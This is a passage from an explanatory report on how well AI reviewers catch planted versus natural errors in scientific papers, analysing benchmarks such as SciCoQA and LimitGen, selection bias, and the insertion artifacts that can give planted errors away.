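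Errors that authors fix before submission never appear in collections of corrections or retractions. Jayaram and colleagues offered authors the reviewing tool PAT before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. In a survey afterwards, 11.6% of 124 respondents at the theory conference STOC and 35.4% of 733 at the machine-learning conference ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took them more than an hour to fix. Smaller errors included missing absolute value signs, reversed inequalities and counts that were off by one. Most authors did not answer the survey, so the percentages may not apply to all submissions, but authors did confirm these errors.

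### How authors make mistakes

Some natural errors are slips. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the main text gives 500 optimization steps and a table gives 1,000. The paper's authors probably knew the right number and forgot to update it in one place. A slip like this leaves a contradiction in the paper, and a tester can imitate it well by changing a number.

Other errors are things the authors believe and reason from, so the later steps and conclusions agree with the mistake. A 2020 conference paper on optimal control, also described by Bianchi and colleagues, is a strong example. Its authors had a model that predicts how a system responds to actions, and data in which the actions were drawn at random from a continuous range. They wanted to bound the model's prediction error for any fixed sequence of actions.

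They tried to convert the average error over random actions into the error for the fixed sequence by multiplying it by a ratio, which is how likely an action is under the fixed sequence divided by how likely it is under the random draw. They claimed that this ratio never exceeds a certain constant. But the ratio does not exist, because a fixed sequence puts all its probability on a single action at each step, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting that exact action. For example, a model that is badly wrong at one action and perfect at all others has zero average error over random actions, but a sequence that uses that one action can have a large error.

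The paper relies on the same kind of step in three places in its appendix. The human checker concluded that the mistake invalidates three of the four main theoretical results. Comparing the lemmas with the theorems would not expose the problem, because the authors derived the theorems from the faulty bound. A reviewer has to know enough probability theory to question the step itself.

To plant this error in a sound paper, a tester would have to alter several derivations and write new theorems to match. Gemini made less thorough changes to the FLAWS paper on collusion rings and left its original results in place.

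Authors can also believe a very simple mistake. One author who used PAT described an "embarrassingly simple" bug that the team had missed for months. Fixing it took seven or eight pages of new technical material, because so much of the paper depended on it.

An error can also be a missing step. In one SPOT paper, by Petersen and Tommasi, a gap in the core arguments for two theorems invalidated most of the paper. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticized only the one section that the gap did not affect, and the expert who checked their criticisms found them wrong. Litvak's deletions look like such gaps, but they remove a step that the original paper contained, and the result may still be correct. In a natural gap, the missing step may not exist and the theorem may be false.

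Finally, the cause of an error may lie outside the paper. Researchers who rerun a study with its original data and code can find coding errors that no reader of the article could see. Zhang and Abernethy and Son and colleagues both excluded such cases because a reviewer couldn't fairly be expected to find them in the manuscript. Their collections of natural errors therefore share a limitation with most planted ones, since a reviewer could do equally well on both kinds of test and still miss every error that originated in the code or raw data.

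### Why known errors are a biased sample

The errors we know about are those that somebody caught and reported. Let vₜ again be the share of type t among all natural errors, and let kₜ be the chance that an error of that type becomes known. Its share among known errors is then

vₜkₜ / Σ vₛkₛ

where the sum runs over all types s. Suppose that wrong formulas and poorly chosen control groups are equally common, but that readers report 10% of the wrong formulas and only 1% of the poor control groups. Wrong formulas will then make up 91% of the known errors. An editor who took the known mix for the true one would conclude that control groups are hardly ever a problem.

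The same selection happens within each type of error. Known errors may be easier to find than undiscovered ones, in which case a detection rate measured on them is too optimistic. But many known errors also got past the authors and several referees, so they may be harder to find than the errors in a typical first draft. The direction of the bias probably depends on whether the reviewer is screening new submissions or auditing published papers.

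In machine learning, authors withdraw about 1.3% of arXiv papers for any reason, while GPT-5 flagged a potentially substantive mistake in roughly a quarter to a third of published papers. The populations differ and some of the flags are wrong, but the gap is far too large for withdrawals to be a complete record of serious errors.

Searching a random sample of papers avoids the bias of waiting for complaints, but it misses the errors that the searcher can't find. Bianchi and colleagues' collection contains only errors that GPT-5 can find, so using it to test GPT-5 would greatly overstate the model's ability. Using several models helps, though each may still miss a lot. *SciCoQA* (2026) combined mismatches between papers and code found by three models with others already known, and reports that each model alone caught only 41% to 56% of the combined set. Nobody has identified all the errors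 in a random sample of papers, so the true mix of errors, by which Litvak suggests weighting detection rates, is unknown.

The best available estimate of the mix of error types is for machine learning, and it is uncertain because GPT-5 may have missed more errors of some types than of others. The only detection rates that Bianchi and colleagues have to correct for this come from planted errors, of which GPT-5 caught 66.7% in mathematics and 55.9% in text. If these rates and those for the other two types also held for natural errors, the correction would change the mix only slightly, lowering mathematics from 54% to 50% of all errors and raising text from 31% to 35%. But if GPT-5 caught only 20% of natural errors in text, with the other rates unchanged, text would account for about 60% of all errors and mathematics for 31%.

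## Are planted errors caught more often than real ones?

Correcting an error count for the errors a model missed, as in the estimate for machine-learning papers, assumes that the model catches planted and natural errors of the same type equally often. The simplest way to check this is to test the same models on both kinds of error, with the same instructions and scoring. *SciCoQA*, a test by Tim Baumgärtner and Iryna Gurevych, comes closest to this. Its strongest models all caught planted errors more often than natural ones, but the gap was largest for GPT-5, which had planted the errors, and two closely related models.

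### A test with both kinds of error

The errors in SciCoQA are mismatches between a paper and its code. In one that was not planted, the paper measures a model's confidence on a question by the share of its sampled answers that are correct, but the code takes the maximum instead of the average. If one answer in five is right, the paper's formula gives 0.2 and the code gives 1. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude ordinary bugs, settings that a user can easily change, and details that programmers routinely omit from a paper.

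The researchers collected natural mismatches from two sources. The first was GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can report problems as "issues". A small language model picked 232 candidates from 10,636 issues, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. The second was a set of 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published study. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these, and the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked every case against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. This left 92 mismatches, 42 from GitHub and 50 from reproduction reports.

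To plant mismatches, GPT-5 read a paper with its code and proposed five small changes to the code. Each change had to concern a core idea of the paper and leave code that would not look faulty by itself. The altered code also had to conflict clearly with the paper or contain something important that the paper doesn't mention. Sampling up to three changes per paper, and later adding 13 more, gave 543 planted mismatches in 204 papers. In one of them, the paper uses the squared magnitude of a complex number to calculate how closely two signals are related, but the altered code squares only the real part. For 3 + 4i, this gives 9 instead of 25. A reader who saw only this example and the one about confidence would struggle to tell which one GPT-5 invented.

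Each tested model received a paper and its code and listed the mismatches it found. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, judged whether any item on the list matched the known mismatch. Its judgments agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 20 natural cases.

### The size of the gap

The table gives detection rates for the eight strongest of the 22 models tested. The last column covers only planted mismatches in computer science, the field most of the natural ones come from.

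| Model | Natural (92) | Planted, all fields (543) | Planted, computer science (286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 48.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 48.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8% | 41.4% | 36.0% |

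GPT-5's detection rate was 28.7 percentage points higher for planted mismatches than for natural ones. The gap was 17.6 points for GPT-5 Mini, 9.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.7 for GPT-OSS 20B. With only 92 natural cases, chance can move the detection rate for natural ones by about ten points in either direction, which could explain the gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS 20B but not the two larger ones.

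The choice of papers accounts for some of the difference. Almost half of the planted mismatches are in fields such as physics, statistics and electrical engineering, where most of the models did better than in computer science, probably because there is less code to search. The median codebase is about 31,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) outside computer science and 53,000 within it. Counting only computer science papers reduces GPT-5's gap to 24.4 points.

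For the five models in the table outside the GPT-5 family, the same restriction to computer science removes most of the gap between planted and natural mismatches. On average, these models caught 43.2% of the planted mismatches and 40.9% of the natural ones, while GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Codex averaged 56.6% and 38.4%. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the gap within either one, because all eight models faced the same 92 natural cases and an unusually hard batch would have lowered both groups' natural rates.

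The scoring slightly favours the natural cases. Most of them have two reference descriptions, one by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and matching either counts as a catch. A planted mismatch has only GPT-5's description. On the 80 natural cases with both descriptions, counting only matches to GPT-5's lowers the catch rates of the five models outside the GPT-5 family by about 2.5 points on average. With equal scoring, the gap between planted and natural cases in computer science for these five models would probably be closer to five points than two.

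So GPT-5 seems to have an advantage on mismatches that it planted, a possibility Baumgärtner and Gurevych acknowledge. The kinds of change that a model generates as meaningful mismatches may also be the kinds it checks for when it reviews code. Xi and colleagues filtered the errors in FLAWS to remove ones that a model could find. Baumgärtner and Gurevych did not remove the planted changes that GPT-5 could find, so nothing offset the advantage.

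### Whether the ranking carries over

GPT-5 ranks first on planted mismatches and ties for fourth on natural ones. It beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13.6 points on the planted set and trails it by 5.4 points on the natural set. The 5.4-point gap is only five cases, too few to establish that Gemini is better, but the natural set doesn't support the large lead GPT-5 has on the planted set. GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, falls from fourth of the eight models on the planted set to last on the natural set.

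Baumgärtner and Gurevych recommend using natural mismatches to judge how much a model catches and planted ones to compare models. They base this on a correlation of 0.94 between the detection rates for the two kinds of mismatch across all 22 models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation rises to 0.98 without the GPT-5 family.

Much of that agreement comes from including very weak models. Rates on the planted set run from 5% to 70%, and almost any sensible test would separate the two extremes. Among the eight models in the table, the correlation is only about 0.47. It returns to about 0.86 without the three GPT-5 models, although five models are too few for much confidence in that figure. The planted set is good for telling strong models from weak ones, but it is less reliable for choosing between two strong models, especially if one is related to the model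 that planted the errors.

### How much the error mix explains

Baumgärtner and Gurevych sort mismatches into three types. GPT-5's detection rates by type are available only for natural and planted cases together.

| Type | Natural | Planted | GPT-5's rate, both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code omission: the code lacks a step that the paper describes | 12 | 55 | 70.1% |
| Paper omission: the code does something important that the paper doesn't mention | 29 | 64 | 51.6% |
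| Difference: the code does something other than what the paper describes | 51 | 424 | 68.0% |

The two sets have different mixes. Paper omissions, which GPT-5 finds hardest, make up 32% of the natural mismatches and only 12% of the planted ones. To see how much this matters, we can keep the rate for each type fixed and change only the mix:

- with the planted mix, (55 × 70.1 + 64 × 51.6 + 424 × 68.0) / 543 ≈ 66.3%
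- with the natural mix, (12 × 70.1 + 29 × 51.6 + 51 × 68.0) / 92 ≈ 63.1%

The error mix therefore explains about 3 of the 29 points. The other 26 come from differences within the error types, including difficulty, field and setting.

The weakness of this calculation is that 86% of the cases behind the combined rates are planted. If GPT-5 does much worse on natural paper omissions than on planted ones, a single combined rate hides that. But the totals limit how much of the gap the mix of types can explain. GPT-5 caught 418 mismatches, 38 of them natural. No matter how those 38 are divided among the three types, the first sum in the formula for the gap, which applies the planted rates to the difference in mix, is between about −2 and +9 points. Under that formula, most of the gap must come from differences within the types.

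This does not mean that omissions are unimportant. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 42 natural mismatches from GitHub (54.8%) but only 15 of the 50 from reproduction reports (30.0%). Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute this difference to type, because half of the mismatches from reproduction reports are paper omissions, compared with four of those from GitHub. We can work out what that explanation would require. Let p be GPT-5's detection rate on natural paper omissions and q its rate on the other natural mismatches, and suppose that neither depends on the source. Then

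4p + 38q = 23 and 25p + 25q = 15

which gives q ≈ 0.61 and p ≈ 0. GPT-5 would have missed practically every natural paper omission. Since it caught 48 paper omissions overall, all 48 would have to be planted ones, a rate of 75%. On everything else, it would have caught 61% of the natural mismatches and 69% of the planted ones, and paper omissions would account for most of the 29-point gap.

That is an extreme case, and the rates probably do depend on the source. People who rebuild a whole study may notice mismatches that are harder to find than those a GitHub user runs into. If so, natural mismatches from reproduction reports are harder to find than others of the same type, and a count of types would not show that either. Measuring detection rates for each type, separately for natural and planted cases, would settle which explanation is right.

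### Other possible causes

Long inputs make mismatches harder to find. Baumgärtner and Gurevych measured how far into the input a model must read to reach the last relevant file. GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the mismatches when that file was within the first 32,000 tokens and 50.7% when it came after 131,000. These rates again combine natural and planted mismatches, so they don't show whether the natural ones lie deeper in the code. Comparing the two sets within computer science makes them closer in length, but it doesn't match individual cases.

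GPT-5 can also leave out a known natural mismatch because it lists others instead. The researchers' combined set of known and model-found mismatches has 129 cases in 20 papers, more than six per paper, while GPT-5 lists an average of 4.6. Its list can therefore be correct and still omit the mismatch that a GitHub user happened to report. The codebases with planted changes presumably contain natural mismatches as well, but GPT-5 chose the planted ones to affect the paper's core ideas, so they may be more likely to make the list.

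Memorization, on the other hand, may make the gap look smaller than it is. The GitHub issues and reproduction reports were public before some of the models finished training, so those models could have read the answers. No such text existed for the changes that GPT-5 had just made to the code. Most of the strongest models did worst on papers from 2025, which they were least likely to have seen in training. If the models remember some of the natural mismatches, the table overstates their ability to find them.

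The instructions for planting errors favoured clear cases. GPT-5 had to make the code conflict with something the paper states, not just implies. Natural mismatches can arise when authors simplify a description for readability, or update the code and forget the manuscript, so they may be less clear. The models also found many of the planted changes without seeing the paper, so some may be detectable from the code alone.

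### Two other collections with both kinds

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces LimitGen, a test with a planted part and a natural part. For the planted part, human experts chose suitable weaknesses for 500 papers on language processing, and GPT-4o edited the text to introduce them. An edit might remove a comparison with competing methods or replace a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. The natural part consists of weaknesses that referees pointed out in 1,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

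GPT-4o scored 52.0% on the planted half and 15.9% on the natural half. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap is not strong evidence that planted weaknesses are easier to find. On the planted half, the model is told which aspect of the paper to examine, such as the experimental design, and offers three criticisms. It succeeds if one of them names the right kind of weakness. A complaint that a paper uses too few datasets could therefore count as a catch even if the model would have made the same complaint about the unaltered paper.

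The 15.9% is a Jaccard index, which is the number of points that both the referees and the model raise, divided by the number that either of them raises. If each raises six points and they share three, the model has found half of the referees' points, but the index is 3/9, or 33%. If the two lists are equally long, an index of 15.9% means that the model matched about 27% of the referees' points. A low index can also mean that the model made good criticisms that no referee raised.

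Even the systems' rankings are hard to compare across the two halves. MARG, a reviewer system in which several AI agents divide the work, led the planted half with 68.1% but scored only 15.2% on the natural half, slightly below GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues point out that MARG writes more comments, which lowers its overlap score. Rescoring both halves of LimitGen with the same rule could still show whether planted weaknesses are easier to find, but the published results don't.

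*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses short solutions to difficult problems instead of papers. Three of its five datasets contain planted errors. GPT-4 altered correct solutions to mathematics and science problems, wrote misleading answers to graduate-level science questions, and put subtle bugs into working programs. Human experts then revised many of the misleading answers to make the errors harder to spot. The natural errors are mainly in a fourth dataset, where doctors marked the mistakes in GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions.

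The errors in the fifth dataset fall between planted and real. Language models argued for both possible answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language, and experts marked the flawed sentences. Nobody told the models to insert particular mistakes, but half the time they had to defend the wrong answer.

The planted errors are in programming and the natural ones are in medicine, so detection rates could differ simply because a model knows more about programming. Recchia and colleagues also selected for difficulty in different ways, keeping only the planted bugs that GPT-4 missed when it checked the program, but favouring medical questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly. The natural errors were made by a language model and may not resemble researchers' mistakes. A better design would use both kinds of error for the same set of questions.

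### Missing information

The effect of error type on detection is clearest for omissions. The eight strongest models in SciCoQA all caught a smaller share of paper omissions than of differences or code omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, caught 41.9% of paper omissions, compared with 56.4% of differences and 62.7% of code omissions.

Code omissions were the easiest type for most of these models, so the difficulty can't simply be that something is missing. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that the paper works as a specification. If it describes a normalization step, a model can check whether the code includes it. Finding an omission in the paper is harder because code always contains many details that no paper would mention. The model has to decide which undescribed details are important enough to report.

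The instructions may have made paper omissions even harder to detect. They ruled out reporting information missing from the paper, such as the values of settings, and a cautious model might have applied this rule to more important omissions. But they also ruled out reporting code that the authors had not provided, and the models still detected code omissions at high rates.

A reviewer who has only the paper may also struggle to notice that something is missing. For one of the seven deletions that every system missed, Litvak removed a psychology paper's statements about preregistration (publicly recording the research plan before the study) and its statement that all measures, manipulations and exclusions had been reported. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the successful ones. Nothing in the remaining text was wrong,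 so to notice the deletion, a reviewer had to know that papers in this field should contain such statements.

For *AbsenceBench* (2025), Harvey Fu and colleagues gave models the original and edited versions of a document and asked which parts were missing. Litvak reports that models did badly at this too. This is some evidence against the idea that a specification makes omissions easy to find, since the original text is the most complete specification possible. Models may be more generally weak at noticing what is absent, though the ones tested date from 2025 or earlier and later ones may do better.

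LimitGen also contains many deletions, such as missing baselines and missing ablation studies (experiments that remove one component of a method to see what it contributes). Two human experts identified 86.0% of the planted weaknesses in a sample of 50, while GPT-4o identified 52.0% across the whole planted half of LimitGen. Letting GPT-4o consult related papers raised its score by 12.2 points. Knowing what comparable studies report probably helps a reviewer notice what a paper lacks.

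The share of omissions in a planted set depends on how the tester builds it. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 could choose freely among the three types, and only 51 of the first 530 mismatches it produced were paper omissions. The researchers added 13 more because they had found this type to be the most critical. Litvak added deletions to make the test harder. A set of only false statements will tend to overstate how well a model does on papers with important omissions, while a set full of deletions could understate it. Nobody knows what share of natural errors in papers are omissions.

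### Comparing scores from different tests

Scores from different tests don't reliably show whether planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, because the tests differ in other ways. In 2025, the best model on SPOT, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the natural errors. In a 2026 test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, about 50 points more. That system was built for reviewing papers and used GPT-5.5, a later model than o3. SPOT includes duplicated figures, whereas Nguyen and colleagues edited text and formulas. Each of their papers also contains dozens of planted errors, and the two tests use different rules for what counts as a catch.

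Using a different model could produce a difference that large even if the errors stayed the same. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. On machine-learning papers, the best and worst models differed by 52.8 percentage points.

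Instructions matter nearly as much. Detailed reviewing instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 11.1% to 51.1% on the machine-learning papers. Shortening those instructions raised GPT-5.5's score from 61.3% to 68.9% on astrophysics papers but lowered it from 81.1% to 76.1% on machine-learning papers.

Scores on planted errors can also be very low. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers from the collection by Dycke and Gurevych, each with one planted error that affects a finding, a result or a conclusion. A system caught the error if its review listed it as a weakness. The best system, a relatively small model trained for reviewing, caught 27%. The reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, a system for automating research, caught 21% with a much larger model. Some of the best system's misses were errors it had noted in its working log but left out of the final review.

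A different choice of tests makes natural errors look easier to find than planted ones, though this conclusion is no better supported than the opposite one. Google's Paper Assistant Tool found 89.7% of the natural errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, more than three times the 27% for planted errors.

Agreement between two tests is also weak evidence that reviewer systems catch about 70% of the errors in real papers. Litvak describes the 71.6% as very similar to Nguyen and colleagues' result for psychology papers, where the best system caught 71 of 100 errors. But Litvak's figure depends on when the rewriting stopped, and Nguyen and colleagues used a different kind of error and a different reviewer system.

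## What can give a planted error away?

A reviewer can catch a planted error without judging the science if the planting leaves a trace, called an insertion artifact. An obvious artifact would be a replacement sentence that reads "we incorrectly assume that the samples are independent", which builders can easily filter out. Less obvious artifacts can come from the edit, from how the tester runs the test, or from what the reviewer already knows about the host paper.

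### Traces in the edited paper

A result may appear in a paper's abstract, a table, a figure and the conclusion, so changing it in one place makes it contradict the others. Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, changed a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35 only in the abstract of an astrophysics paper. A program could find that error without any knowledge of astrophysics by listing every number in the paper and looking for near-matches.

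In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych had a language model update the related text, tables and captions to match each planted error, but they didn't change the figures. A reviewer that reads images could therefore catch a changed result by comparing it with a plot. This didn't matter in their own test, because the systems they tested read only text.

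Nguyen and colleagues had their checking model discard an edit as a typo if, for example, nothing later in the paper used the changed value. This filter makes the remaining errors more likely to matter, but it also means that an unchanged passage elsewhere in the paper often conflicts with them.

An edit can also differ in style from the text around it. A language model making the edit may write smoother sentences than the authors did, or explain something they would have taken for granted. Another model could detect this difference from word probabilities. It assigns each possible next word a probability p based on the preceding text, and the surprise of the word that appears is −log₂ p bits. If "4" has a probability of 0.5 and "6" has a probability of 0.01, their surprises are 1 bit and about 6.6 bits. A sudden change in surprise could show where an edit begins.

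A word can be improbable because of the error itself, not because the error was planted. In the sentence about a 200-fold speedup that cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes, "6" is improbable because the arithmetic is wrong, and a good reviewer should notice that. Nobody seems to have measured how often word probabilities give away planted errors for other reasons.

The style of an edit can also make a planted error harder to detect. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) wrote up experiments from published machine-learning papers as proposals of about 1,000 words and had a language model plant a flaw in a copy of each. The median edit changed 2% of the text. The tested models then had to choose the sounder proposal in each pair. One model chose a flawed version because it openly disclosed a small leak of information to the method, which the model rated above an unspecified procedure.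 The extra detail made the flawed proposal look more rigorous, so a trace like this would lower the detection rate.

Edits to a paper's LaTeX source can also break references. If an edit deletes an equation's label, LaTeX still produces a PDF but prints two question marks wherever the text refers to that equation. Deleting a sentence can leave a later phrase such as "this correction" with nothing to refer to.

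Xi and colleagues dropped altered papers that failed to compile. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, describes a planted-error test that uses only host papers whose source compiles without errors. Neither rule would catch the question marks, because LaTeX gives only a warning when a reference is missing.

### Memory, shared habits and hints

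A reviewer may detect a planted error because the altered paper differs from the original. Most host papers are public, so a model's training data may include them, and a reviewer system with web search could find the original and compare the two. GPT-5's planted changes in *SciCoQA* were new, but the code it changed was already public, so a model could have memorized the original version.

A model can also misremember the original paper. In one example from Ebadian and colleagues, a model chose the flawed proposal because it matched something that the model recalled but the original paper did not contain.

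Once a test set is public, models can also train on it. Ebadian and colleagues warn that models trained on their pairs could learn surface cues from how the pairs were built. They released only part of the set openly and put an identifying string in the files, which can help show whether a model has trained on them.

The model that plants the errors and the model that looks for them may also share habits, which could explain why GPT-5 did better on the mismatches it had planted. For example, a model that tends to plant unfair comparisons may also tend to check for them. Shared habits would help the reviewing model even if the edit read perfectly. Xi and colleagues used two models to plant errors partly to guard against this.

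Too many errors in one paper can also give them away. Nguyen and colleagues put all the edits that passed their checks into one copy of each paper, about 45 on average. Bianchi and colleagues' figures imply 6.5 objective mistakes per machine-learning paper, roughly a seventh as many. A reviewer that finds several reversed signs may start checking every sign, and planted errors can contradict one another.

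Planting many errors in one paper also makes random comments look more accurate. Suppose a reviewer criticizes 10 of a paper's 200 passages at random. On average, the reviewer hits 5% of the altered passages, however many there are. But the average share of comments that land on an error rises from 0.5% when one passage is altered to 22.5% when 45 are. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the effect of lucky hits by also requiring the reviewer's explanation to match the error.

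The instructions can reveal that there is an error to find. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 pairs of proposals that at least one of three strong models had got wrong. Telling the model that one proposal contained a flaw raised the scores of both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and naming the category of flaw raised them further. Part of the first increase may come from how the researchers chose the pairs. They selected them partly based on these two models' failures, so both models might have done somewhat better on a second attempt with the same prompt. That would not explain the additional gain from naming the category.

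Even showing two versions side by side is a hint, because the reviewer can see where they differ. When models rated each proposal separately, their accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when they saw both together. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, rated the original above the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The FLAWS test contains a smaller hint. Xi and colleagues limited each quotation to the length of the longest passage in the answer key, to stop models from quoting whole pages. A model could use that limit to guess how long the altered passage is.

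### Which traces make a test invalid?

Some traces of a planted error also appear when authors make the mistake themselves. One paper gives 500 optimization steps in its text and 1,000 in a table. This is a natural error, but it looks just like a contradiction left by a careless edit made to plant an error.

Natural errors leave traces in code as well. In the SciCoQA mismatch where the code takes a maximum instead of an average, the code also calculates the average but doesn't use it as the confidence score. In another natural mismatch, the paper describes adding up gradients over several training steps, but the lines that would do this are disabled in the code. Noticing such leftovers is a useful part of a reviewer's work.

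A trace invalidates the test if it exists only because the error was planted and lets the reviewer succeed without finding anything wrong with the paper. Other traces change how hard the test is but leave it valid.

| Trace | Could a natural error come with it? | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with an unchanged copy | Yes, if the authors updated one place and forgot another | Valid, but too easy if planted errors leave contradictions more often |
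| Change of style or word probability | Sometimes, for example where a co-author added a paragraph | Invalid if the reviewer reacts to the style alone |
| Damaged formatting or references | Yes, in a careless draft | Invalid if the damage points to the error |
| Memory of the published original | No, if the manuscript is new | Invalid |
| Habits shared by writer and reviewer | Possibly, if the authors used a similar model | Favours related models |
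| Too many errors | Only in an unusually bad paper | Valid, but the setting is unrealistic |
| Being told that an error is present | Not in ordinary refereeing | Valid for a targeted search, but not for an ordinary review |

The effect of contradictions depends on how common they are in planted errors compared with natural ones. Suppose that 90% of planted errors contradict another passage but only 40% of natural ones do. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors with a contradiction and 20% of those without will catch 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74% of the planted errors and 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44% of the natural ones. The test overstates the detection rate by 30 points, even though no single planted error is unfair.

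### Hiding part of the input

One way to look for artifacts is to hide information that a reviewer should need and check whether the reviewer still succeeds. This test comes from research on language inference, where a system decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the second sentence still performed well.

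The classifier could do this because the people who wrote the second sentences to order had habits. One person, given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, contradicted it by writing that she was not taking money for them. A classifier can learn that "not" often indicates a contradiction without knowing anything about the woman. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the words that most strongly suggest a contradiction.

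Text written by language models contains similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same test on sentences written by three language models, and classifiers again did well without seeing the first sentence of each pair. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also worked much better on other models' sentences than on sentences written by people. This suggests that language models share some writing patterns, so a reviewer model may still be able to use these clues when a different model planted the errors.

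A tester could apply the idea to papers as follows:

1. Take the passage with the planted error and the same passage from the clean copy.
2. Show the reviewer one of them at a time, in random order and without the rest of the paper, and ask whether it contains an error.
3. Set aside errors that a reader can establish from the passage alone, such as percentages that add up to 115.
4. For the remaining errors, compare how often the reviewer flags the altered passages and the original ones.

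Nothing in the abstract shows whether the ratio should be 0.34 or 0.35, so a reviewer that sees only the abstract should flag both versions equally often. If it flags 0.35 more often, it is probably using an artifact or its memory of the paper.

For SciCoQA, Baumgärtner and Gurevych ran the closest test on research papers. They asked models to find mismatches between a paper and its code, but gave them only the code. The table shows the average detection rates of the eight strongest models.

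| | Paper and code | Code only | Code-only rate as a share of the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mismatches | 39.9% | 20.8% | 52% |
| Planted mismatches | 52.5% | 36.3% | 69% |

The models needed the paper to find some mismatches, but they found many without it. Artifacts aren't necessarily the reason, because many codebases include a readme that summarizes the paper, comments can describe what the code should do, and the models may remember the paper from training. Natural mismatches are a useful comparison because the models have the same kinds of help in finding them.

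Without the paper, all eight models kept a larger share of their detection rate on planted mismatches than on natural ones. For GPT-5, which had planted the mismatches, the shares were almost equal, at 73% for planted and 71% for natural, but the difference was much larger for some of the other models. Among the five models outside the GPT-5 family, the average gap in detection rate between planted and natural mismatches grew from 6.6 points with the paper to 14.1 points without it. So planted changes seem easier to see in the code itself than natural ones, and not only for the GPT-5 family.

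The small size of the edits may help give a planted error away. On average, GPT-5 changed code in 1.1 files, adding 2.4 lines and removing 3.1, so the surrounding comments and variable names may still match the original method. An author who had used a different method from the start would be more likely to have written comments and names that fit it.

But the planted and natural mismatches also differ in error mix and field. The natural ones more often involve code that does something the paper doesn't mention, which should be especially hard to recognize without the paper. The planted ones more often come from fields with less code to search. The published code-only rates don't separate these causes, so we can't attribute all of the extra 14 points to artifacts.

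### Training a classifier

A tester can also train a classifier to tell edited passages from original ones. The training and test passages should come from different papers, because otherwise the classifier might memorize a paper's wording. With equal numbers of edited and original passages, accuracy near 50% on the test papers means the classifier found no usable trace of the editing. If accuracy is much higher, the words the classifier relies on may reveal the cause.

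A classifier's high accuracy at picking out passages with planted errors doesn't prove that the planting left an artifact, since some errors are visible in a single passage. To check, the tester can add passages that the language model used for planting has reworded without changing the meaning. If the classifier groups those with the planted errors, it is detecting the model's writing. Low accuracy from a simple classifier is only weak evidence that there is no artifact, because a strong reviewer might notice something the classifier cannot.

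No paper benchmark discussed so far appears to have reported such a test. Ebadian and colleagues come closest, with an automatic check that rejects pairs if unnatural prose or another cue reveals which version is flawed. But that check relies on a language model to detect the cues. A trained classifier could find patterns across hundreds of edits that nobody would notice in a single pair.

They did check the reasons that models gave for their choices. They showed each pair in both orders, and models often chose the sound proposal in only one order, which might mean that the models simply picked whichever came first. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each explanation for a correct choice with a description of the planted flaw that the tested models had not seen. More than 86% of these explanations from the more capable models identified the flaw, compared with 75.7% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5,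 a smaller model.

Most of these choices were therefore not lucky guesses. But a correct explanation doesn't rule out an artifact, because the reviewer could notice an odd sentence first and then work out what is wrong in that passage.

### Planting harmless rewordings

Harmless rewordings can also serve as a control for the reviewer. The model that plants the errors rewrites other passages to a similar extent without changing their meaning, and the tester counts how often the reviewer flags them. Suppose a test scores only where the reviewer flags an error, and the reviewer flags 60% of the passages with planted errors, 15% of the reworded passages and 5% of the untouched ones. The 10-point difference between reworded and untouched passages would be a reaction to the rewriting, which may also have contributed to the 60%.

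Dycke and Gurevych ran a related control, apparently the only one so far in a test built on full papers. Besides 391 flawed-reasoning versions of 133 papers, they made 540 versions with harmless changes. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. They then measured how much the reviews of each version differed from the review of the original in attention to soundness, share of positive comments and overall score.

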